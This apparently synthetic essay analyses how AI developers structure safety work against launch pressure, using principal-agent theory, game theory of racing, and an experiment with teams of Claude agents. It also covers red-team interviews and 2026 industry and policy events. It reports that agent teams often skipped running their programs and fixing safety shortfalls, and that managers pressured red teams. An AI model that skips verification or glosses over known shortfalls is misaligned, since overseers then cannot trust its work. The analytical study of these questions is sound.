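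The developers were keen on requirements that helped them or their users. For example, the law requires certain AI systems to keep logs, and the developers already wanted better logs to trace errors that customers reported. They were much less keen on formal risk management and technical documentation, which they thought mainly served auditors. Afterwards one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competes with product quality for time and resources. Final responsibility for compliance stayed with the governance officer.

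This was one short workshop, studied by the person who ran it. Still, it suggests that a shared duty creates a shared interest mostly where the two goals already overlap. The difficult cases in an AI company are those where safety and product goals don't overlap.

### Why people neglect work that is hard to measure

The main theoretical objection comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

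An engineer with both launch and safety duties has the same problem. Suppose the engineer has 10 hours to divide between them. An hour of launch work is worth 3 to the company, which observes all launch work and pays 3 for each hour. An hour of safety work is worth 5, but the company observes only 20% of safety work. If it pays 5 for each hour it observes, the engineer earns an average of 1 per hour of safety work.

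| Hours on safety | Hours on launch | Engineer's average pay | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

An engineer who wants to earn as much as possible will spend all 10 hours on the launch, which is the worst result for the company. This can happen even if the engineer is careful and doesn't belong to a capabilities camp.

The company could pay 15 for each hour of safety work it observes, which raises the average to 3. But this makes the engineer's income uncertain. If the company has a 20% chance of observing any given hour, an engineer who spends all 10 hours on safety has an 11% chance of earning nothing. Most people would want extra pay to take that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cost of the risk is ½*rα*²*σ*², where *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk, *α* is the pay per unit of measured performance,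 and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error. Because *α* is squared, tripling the pay rate makes the risk nine times as costly.

A fixed salary is often better than bonuses. If neither task earns a bonus, the engineer loses no pay by spending five hours on safety when a manager asks for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the company can measure one of the tasks well. The company can also restrict the competing task, for example by forbidding launch work on two days a week. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more rules of this kind where performance is hard to measure, which is one explanation for bureaucracy.

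A bonus for achieving both safety and speed gives a team little incentive to be careful when accidents are rare. Suppose everyone on a team gets $50,000 if the model launches on time and causes no serious incident within a year. Extra testing would cut the chance of an incident from 4% to 2% but lower the chance of an on-time launch from 90% to 70%. With the extra testing, the expected bonus is $50,000 × 0.70 × 0.98 = $34,300. Without it, the expected bonus is $50,000 × 0.90 × 0.96 = $43,200. The extra testing therefore lowers each team member's expected bonus by $8,900.

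#### The case for separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers, and found that it is never best to make both responsible for the same task. Both workers' pay would have to depend on the same imperfect measure, so the employer would have to compensate two people for the risk without getting any more work done.

They also found that a company should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to the other. It can then offer a large bonus for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the work that is hard to measure. An AI company that did this would pay launch engineers bonuses and safety researchers fixed salaries.

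Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out some good reasons to combine the jobs. It assumes that doing one task doesn't make anyone better at another, but an engineer who helped build an AI model may know where to look for its flaws. Some tasks also can't be separated, as they acknowledge, because a worker can usually go faster by taking less care. An engineer who chooses training data, for example, affects both the capabilities and the safety of an AI model.

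People also care about more than pay. If the engineer in the example places a personal value of more than 2 on an hour of safety work, on top of the pay, that hour is worth more than the 3 from launch work, and the engineer will choose safety. Cross-cutting mandates therefore work best for people who already worry about the danger, and less well for those who don't, whose interests the mandates were supposed to change.

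### Paying people to argue one side

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make another argument for separate jobs in *Advocates*. They wanted to explain why organizations so often give people a side to defend, as courts do with prosecutors and defense lawyers, instead of asking everyone to look for the truth. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their reasoning that an employer often can't verify how hard someone searched for evidence, or write a contract about what they found, so it rewards them according to the decision it makes. This works badly for someone who has to investigate both sides, because the two findings can cancel out.

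Suppose an AI company plans a limited release of a model. It would hold the model back if it had only evidence of danger, and release it to everyone if it had only evidence that the model is safe and useful. With both kinds of evidence or neither, it would keep to the limited release. A search for either kind succeeds half the time, and the company pays its analyst a reward whenever the plan changes.

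An analyst who looks only for danger will change the plan 50% of the time, and so will one who investigates both sides, because the plan then changes only when exactly one kind of evidence turns up. The second investigation doubles the work without raising the expected reward. With these numbers, no reward based on the company's decision will get one person to do both.

The company can solve the problem by using two advocates, one paid only if it holds the model back and the other only if it releases the model to everyone. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens 25% of the time if both search. An advocate who doesn't search never wins, so a reward of four times the cost of searching is just enough to make each of them search, and the company gets both investigations.

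A company can often read the evidence itself and reward people for finding it. Kim (2014) extended the theory to contracts that reward people for evidence and still found that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones.

If both advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence of danger early, a full release is ruled out and the other has little reason to keep working. Beniers and colleagues therefore suggest that advocates take turns, as when a ministry proposes a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. In an AI company, the product team could first make its case for a full release. The company would then reward the safety team for finding evidence that changes the decision to a limited release. The company would pay less in rewards this way, but the process would take longer or leave each side less time to search.

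In these models nobody can hide or forge evidence. A real advocate for a release might run a worrying test and leave it out of the report, so a company would need rules that give both sides access to all test results. The models also leave out how years of arguing against the same colleagues might affect people. Factions often start when people spend most of their time with their own side, as separate advocates would.

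### An experiment with teams of AI agents

An AI company would be unlikely to agree to assign safety duties to employees at random and measure how many accidents followed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment with AI agents in place of employees.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program was tested on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, while the budget allowed for treating at most 14. The agents knew both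 goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Sometimes a single agent did all the work. In the ordinary team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

Teams generally caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents. The gap was almost 60 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. It was 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1.

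The researchers then tried to close the gap in several ways:

- Reviewers had to approve each coder's part. In some versions the reviewers were separate agents, in others the coders reviewed each other, and in others the project manager did it.
- The same reviewers received instructions to check the safety of the whole program.
- All nine agents could talk in a group chat.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, and had to fix any problem they saw.
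- Coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do.
- The project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work.
- One coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and the power to change anyone's code.
- The team had both the safety lead and the written requirements.

Only the combination of the lead and the document reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. The safety lead alone was next best. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap, and on this task, neither did making every coder responsible. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases some of these arrangements caught than the ordinary team did:

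| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60 | 36 | 35 | 1 | 5 |
| Group chat | 54 | 16 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Written safety requirements | 54 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Safety lead | 79 | 23 | 38 | 16 | −1 |
| Lead and requirements | 84 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 11 |

A higher number isn't necessarily better, because catching more cases usually meant treating more people and spending more money. The researchers aimed for the choice a single agent makes when it knows everything about the task.

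To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover how many patients it missed. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap between single agents and teams shrank by 84%. This doesn't prove that these behaviors caused the gap, since the researchers only observed them. The written requirements had almost no effect on the three behaviors, and probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

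The results were less clear on another task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. The most viewed articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between accuracy and views. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The safety lead and document together helped again, but a safety lead alone improved the average score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

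In a final set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead who had authority over the team but stood outside the normal chain of command made the team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

#### Lessons for human staff

In the experiment, telling all eight coders that they were responsible for safety did little on the sepsis task. The single agent, which also had both duties, usually did much better than the ordinary team. Combining the duties seems to work better when one person or agent is responsible for the safety of the whole product and has the power to change it.

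People can also fail to act when they think someone else might. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

The experiment with AI teams can't show whether shared duties weaken factions, because the teams had no factions. Srinivasan and colleagues gave all the agents the same goals, and no agent had a bonus to lose or a friend on the product team. The AI safety lead could rewrite a colleague's code without risking a promotion, but a human safety lead with the same formal power might use it much less. The researchers also tested only Claude models, and the gaps varied so much between tasks that the exact numbers probably won't carry over to other settings.

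Other developers of AI teams have deliberately given agents opposing roles. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their company's financial analysis system, in which critic agents can reject other agents' work. They report that the system catches more than 90% of errors before users see them. But they didn't compare it with a team whose agents share the same duties, and a wrong invoice total is easier to recognize than a bad trade-off between safety and cost.

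### Interviews with red teamers

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix problems before users find them. The developers and defenders on the other side are called the blue team. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or were closely involved in it.

Most participants who worked in companies had little power. In 11 of the interviews, people described red teaming that began only after the developers had built the software, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes and a late launch. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team win. Another participant's team broke into the system behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

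Red teams were also short of people and computing power. One project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said firms trying to catch up with the market leaders pay less attention to security. The engineer's company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on safety, but was content to be "the second least" compliant, since stricter rules would make the product less pleasant to use.

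Separating these teams annoyed the developers but didn't make the teams independent enough to resist pressure from managers. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development. Changes are easier to make then and people are less attached to their designs, which is a good argument for embedding.

One participant in their interviews warned that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the flaws that this knowledge suggests, and become less creative. They may then miss an attack that an outsider would try.

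Four of the 17 already had both kinds of duty. Three were engineers who also did red teaming, and one was a product manager responsible for it. Having both didn't always end the rivalry. One of the engineers, who worked on an app for trying on clothes and makeup, mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides.

The study is a useful account of how organizations can weaken safety testing, but it can't show how common these problems are. More than half of the participants had under a year of experience in red teaming, and many worked on ordinary products such as shopping or education apps. A frontier developer has more money and faces more outside attention and more pressure to launch.

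### Embedded or separate

Embedded safety staff hear about design choices while they are still easy to change. They can also fix many problems themselves, and a product manager may trust their advice more after working with them for a year. But the product manager may control their pay and workload. Embedded staff who rarely meet other safety staff may also gradually accept the product team's idea of a reasonable risk.

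A separate safety team can keep its own standards and say unwelcome things more safely. But it usually learns less and learns it later, and other employees can easily come to see it as an obstacle.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these advantages trade off. A safety problem gets fixed only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the company to act:

| | Flaws noticed | Share of those reported | Share of those fixed | Total fixed |
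|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded, product manager decides promotions | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Separate team | 50% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Embedded, safety managers decide promotions | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% |

Here embedding is slightly better than separation even if the embedded staff report only half of what they notice, because those reports come early. If they reported only 40%, the separate team would do better. A company could estimate some of these numbers by planting a few known flaws in a test version of a model and seeing which ones get reported to the managers who decide whether to launch.

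Whether to combine the two duties also depends on the kind of flaw. For common problems, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, early fixes are valuable and nobody has much reason to hide the issue. A flaw that could stop a major launch puts far more pressure on an embedded employee, so a separate team is more useful for such flaws.

Making one manager responsible for both safety and products has a similar weakness. That manager can settle a dispute over chips quickly, but others may not learn what the company gave up. When two managers disagree, they have to explain the choice to someone above them. A joint manager should therefore record major trade-offs so that the board can check them.

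### Mixed designs

The most promising compromise is to embed safety staff in product teams but let a separate safety department decide their pay, promotions and next job. Many companies already do this with accountants who work in a business unit but report to the chief financial officer. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators similarly recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with no responsibility for the shuttle program's schedule or costs.

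This makes the embedded employee less dependent on the product manager, who can still comment on the employee's work but can't block a promotion because the employee gave an inconvenient warning.

This arrangement still leaves the problem of measuring performance. A safety department in another building can't easily see whether an embedded employee is doing good work. If it judges employees by how many objections they raise, they will raise a lot, including many about trivial risks. It could instead examine a sample of each person's work in detail, and later check which warnings turned out to be right. It should also credit employees for flaws they fixed quietly with the product team, since these may never appear in a report.

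The product team may also see the embedded employee as a spy and stop inviting them to meetings. This is less likely if the employee spends much of the week helping to build the product. But that gives them two jobs again, so the company should reserve some of their time for safety work and not let the product manager reassign that time.

Rotation can stop embedded staff from getting too close to one team. For much the same reason, American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years. A shorter term would suit AI companies, where products change faster, but someone who leaves after six months has barely learned how the model works. Where people go next also matters, because a capabilities researcher who will return to their old manager after a year in safety has a good reason not to upset that manager.

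A developer could combine embedding, the safety lead from the AI experiment, and the separate advocates from economic theory. Embedded staff would deal with routine flaws during development. One named safety lead would answer for the safety of the whole model and could delay it. A small separate team of advocates, with its own budget and access to every test result, would attack the finished model and argue against releasing it. The combination would cost more than any one of these measures, and no one has tested it in an AI company.

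The safety department and the product teams usually still report to the same chief executive. Embedded staff would therefore have better protection if a board committee appointed the head of safety and had to approve any plan to close the department.

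## Agreements that bind competing developers together

A board committee can protect a safety department from the company's chief executive, but it can't stop a competitor from launching first. Suppose a safety team asks for two more months of testing, and the product team agrees that the tests would be useful. The product team may still object that a competitor will launch in one month. The two teams then stop arguing about the model and argue instead over whether the safety team cares if the company survives and whether the product team cares about anything besides its survival.

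Fear of falling behind competitors strengthens the people at an AI company who want to move fast, because colleagues who worry about the risks end up siding with them. An agreement between competing companies could remove that fear, if they could make one they would all keep.

### Why both firms race

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

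| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

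Trusting B more doesn't give A a reason to slow down. If A's managers see a 50% chance that B will slow down, slowing down is worth 1.5 to A on average and racing is worth 2.5. If they raise their estimate to 90%, slowing down is worth 2.7 and racing 3.7. Racing stays ahead by 1, so A's safety staff can't win the argument for slowing down by showing that decent people run B.

They might win it by showing that the payoffs are wrong. If racing alone could cause a disaster that ruins the racer too, the lone racer's payoff might be 2 instead of 4. Slowing down is then A's best choice whenever it is more than 50% sure that B will do the same. So two camps in a company can disagree about speed because they disagree about how much the company would gain by racing alone.

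Anthropic has doubted that one company can achieve much alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the education writer Downes (2026) quotes its view that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing.

### Promises that take effect together

Now suppose each firm can sign a commitment to slow down that binds only if the other firm signs as well. If either refuses, both go on racing. A's payoffs are:

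| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3 | 1 |
| A refuses | 1 | 1 |

A loses nothing by signing. If B also signs, A gets 3 instead of 1, and if B refuses, A still gets 1. An unconditional promise is much riskier, because A would get 0 if B raced.

A's staff would also learn why their colleagues want to move fast. A product manager who wants to race only because B is racing has no reason to oppose signing. Anyone who still objects must want speed for another reason, such as revenue or patients waiting for new drugs, and the company can discuss that reason directly.

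An agreement among more than two firms needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and a few holdouts, including the United States, have prevented that for 30 years. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a lower threshold of 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, whose companies could then compete without its limits. AI developers would also have to choose between letting any holdout block the agreement and letting some competitors operate outside it.

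### Cheating that nobody sees

A firm that signs and then secretly races gets 4, while the honest firm gets 0. Suppose the honest firm discovers this with probability *d*, early enough that both go back to racing and get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Honesty is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice whenever *d* is below one third. If *d* is 20%, cheating is worth 3.4.

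Signing also becomes risky with *d* at 20%, because an honest firm whose partner cheats can expect only 0.2, less than the 1 it would get by racing from the start. If *q* is the chance that B is honest, A gains by signing only if 3*q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*) is more than 1, so *q* must be above about 29%. But A can work out that B gains by cheating, so it has little reason to believe that *q* is that high.

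Penalties make cheating less attractive. If getting caught also brings a fine of 3 units, a firm gains from cheating only when *d* is below one sixth. Repeated dealings help too, because a firm that gains 1 by cheating today may lose 2 in every later round once its partner stops cooperating. But the threat of those losses does little to deter a firm that expects its lead to become permanent, which might happen if AI models start designing their own successors.

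Some cheating would be fairly easy to detect, since the largest training runs need enormous data centers. It would be much harder to notice that a company had found a better training method, or was using a powerful model internally without releasing it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

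The merge-and-assist clause bound OpenAI whether or not anyone else made the same promise, and no other frontier developer appears to have done so.

A mutual version of OpenAI's clause could change the incentives in the two-firm game. Suppose both firms had promised that whichever fell behind would join the leader, and that they would split the total of 4 equally. If only one firm raced, each would then get 2. A firm would get 3 by slowing down instead of 2 by racing if the other slowed down, and 2 instead of 1 if the other raced, so both would slow down. OpenAI's actual clause promised help without asking for a share in return, so it gave neither OpenAI nor its competitors a financial reason to slow down.

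OpenAI also decided for itself whether the conditions of its promise had been met. If its executives had put a competitor's chance of success at 45% and outside experts had put it at 55%, nobody could have made OpenAI stop.

From 2019 the promise also depended on Microsoft, because its investment deal let it block any merger, a provision Dario Amodei had objected to. OpenAI could perhaps have helped a competitor without merging, but Microsoft wanted to sell OpenAI's models and had little reason to welcome this either.

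OpenAI nevertheless kept citing the clause as a safeguard. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives. OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganized in 2025. According to Euronews (2026), the new principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise to step aside. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also finds a shift in emphasis from long-term safety towards questions such as who benefits from AI.

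Sam Altman's blog that month suggests one reason for the change. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could reasonably dislike a promise to help whichever project is ahead.

OpenAI dropped the promise from its principles just as it might have begun to matter. The conditions that would trigger it were remote in 2018, but by 2026 people at several companies thought they were close to automating AI research. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company may not consider the promise void. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever invoked it, even in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic.

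### A letter that competitors could sign together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter says that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

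The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other competitors, and included both people who build more capable models and people who study the dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, who leads research there with him, both signed, as did the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. So did Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety work lacked chips, also signed.

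This coalition included members from both sides of the usual divide over safety and speed. They sacrificed little by joining, because none of them had to give up a launch or any chips.

#### Asking for the brakes

People who disagree about slowing down can still agree to make it possible. Suppose the tools for a slowdown cost 1 unit to build, a slowdown itself costs 10, and it prevents a loss of 50 if the danger is real. Suppose also that everyone will get a clear warning in time. Someone who builds the tools and waits then pays for a slowdown only if it turns out to be necessary:

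| Estimated chance that the danger is real | Value of building the tools and waiting | Value of slowing down now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.6 | −9.5 |
| 10% | 3 | −5 |
| 40% | 15 | 10 |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% would vote against a slowdown today, and someone who puts it at 40% would vote for one if that were the only choice on offer. Both should sign a letter that asks for the tools, and only someone who puts the danger below 2.5% should refuse.

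The agreement depends on the warning coming in time, though. If there is only a 50% chance of that, waiting is worth 7 to the person at 40%, who would now rather slow down immediately. The person at 10% would still rather wait, because waiting is worth 1 and an immediate slowdown is a loss. These two people could therefore sign the same letter and later disagree about whether to slow down immediately.

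The signers' comments show a similar range of views. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, also warned of unprecedented risks, but asked only for development driven by "responsibility and thoughtfulness". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, saw US support as essential to the liberties of the free world. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wanted much better coordination.

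John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Managers at two competing companies might both accept a joint slowdown, but if each assumes that the other would refuse, neither will propose one. If they see each other's names under a public letter, they have a reason to ask.

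The signers addressed the government, so they also didn't have to accuse their own employers of anything. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, signed too, which presumably made signing easier for more junior employees.

#### What came of it

Executives soon took up the signers' language. In September, Amodei and Altman both called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Amodei's essay linked to the letter. The letter's influence on them is hard to judge because the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had also alarmed people by then.

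The letter hasn't given anyone the power to slow the industry down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after the executives' September statements. The closest thing to the international effort the signers wanted may be a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with taking steps to set one up. A hotline could help the two governments notice a danger, but they would still need a way to slow down together.

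### The executives' turn

Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step but could not take the other two alone.

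Amodei had opposed a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior by studying them. An extra year or two to study current models could be very useful. Evaluators inside each company would also make promises easier to verify. In the two-firm game, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% lowers the value of cheating from 3.4 to 2.5, which is less than an honest firm gets.

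The leaders of the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not all mean the same thing by it. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body. Elon Musk wanted competitors to review each other's models before release.

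Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement only to withhold capabilities would be much weaker, because companies could still use unreleased models to build the next generation of AI, which especially worried Amodei.

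Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The White House produced an accord on September 29. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't limit how fast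 companies develop AI, but good auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce.

### How competition law gets in the way

Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself, and executives who make one can go to prison. If two developers agree not to train a stronger model before June, a prosecutor could call that a restriction on output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

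A good motive may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that clients who shopped for the cheapest engineer would get dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

Courts have some reason to be strict, because competitors who are allowed to slow down together might delay a safety improvement as readily as a dangerous product. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

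Conditional promises raise a separate antitrust problem because one company has to tell another what it would do. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a public conference call with investors to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. An AI developer that says "We will slow down if you do" is making a similar offer, although regulators might treat a safety proposal differently.

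Several kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Companies can probably share warnings about dangerous model behavior, as long as they don't also share prices or launch plans. In 2014, American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants some protection from competition claims. It did this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Companies may also jointly ask for a law, even one that would restrict them all.

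### Anthropic's plan for a law

A law could bind developers that would never sign an agreement, without requiring competitors to make a private deal. On November 30, Amodei proposed one with five main parts, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release.
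- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research got faster. Suppose a company needs three months to develop each generation of models. It can produce four generations a year, and a two-month wait after each one reduces this to 2.4. If better AI cuts the development time to one month, the wait reduces the number from twelve to four. Even instant development would allow only about six generations a year. But a company might respond by trying to improve its models more in each generation, which the waiting period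 doesn't limit.

Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also promised not to use a new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Smaller research projects continued.

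According to the two-firm game, no company should do this alone. Perhaps a six-week delay does little harm to a leading developer, or Anthropic's leaders care more about safety than the game's payoffs assume. They may also expect to win over regulators and recruits. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. These incentives are useful, but only a much longer delay would show how strong they are.

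OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman helped write and which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News explains that a company would have to prove its safeguards before moving up a level. OpenAI wants to measure a model's level partly by how well it predicts text. Pachocki admitted that companies calculate this differently, so a competitor's score would be hard to check. OpenAI didn't explain what the government would do about a company that broke the limits.

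#### Too much or too little

VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

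Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His concern that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first is an objection to stopping alone. He also points to AI's benefits and thinks companies can build it safely, and those would be reasons not to stop even if everyone else did. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. His answer would show how much of the disagreement a conditional agreement could remove.

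Mowshowitz also doubts that the proposed rules would have much force, because a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed very little.

#### The leaked bill

A month earlier, in October, Politico had published a weaker, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft required no license for evaluators and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

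By the end of November, Amodei was asking for licensed testers and a regulator that could block models. He also wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may have thought the first draft was the most Congress would accept.

Some people preferred the narrower version. The draft defined a catastrophic risk using almost the same thresholds for casualties and dollar damage as California's SB 53. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports a clear threshold of this kind because a vague one could let a president shut down companies for political reasons.

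#### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to keep out competitors. Sacks wrote that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs.

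The concern that fixed costs weigh more on small developers is sound. If complying with the law costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million pays 40%. Congress could exempt small developers, and SB 53 already applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

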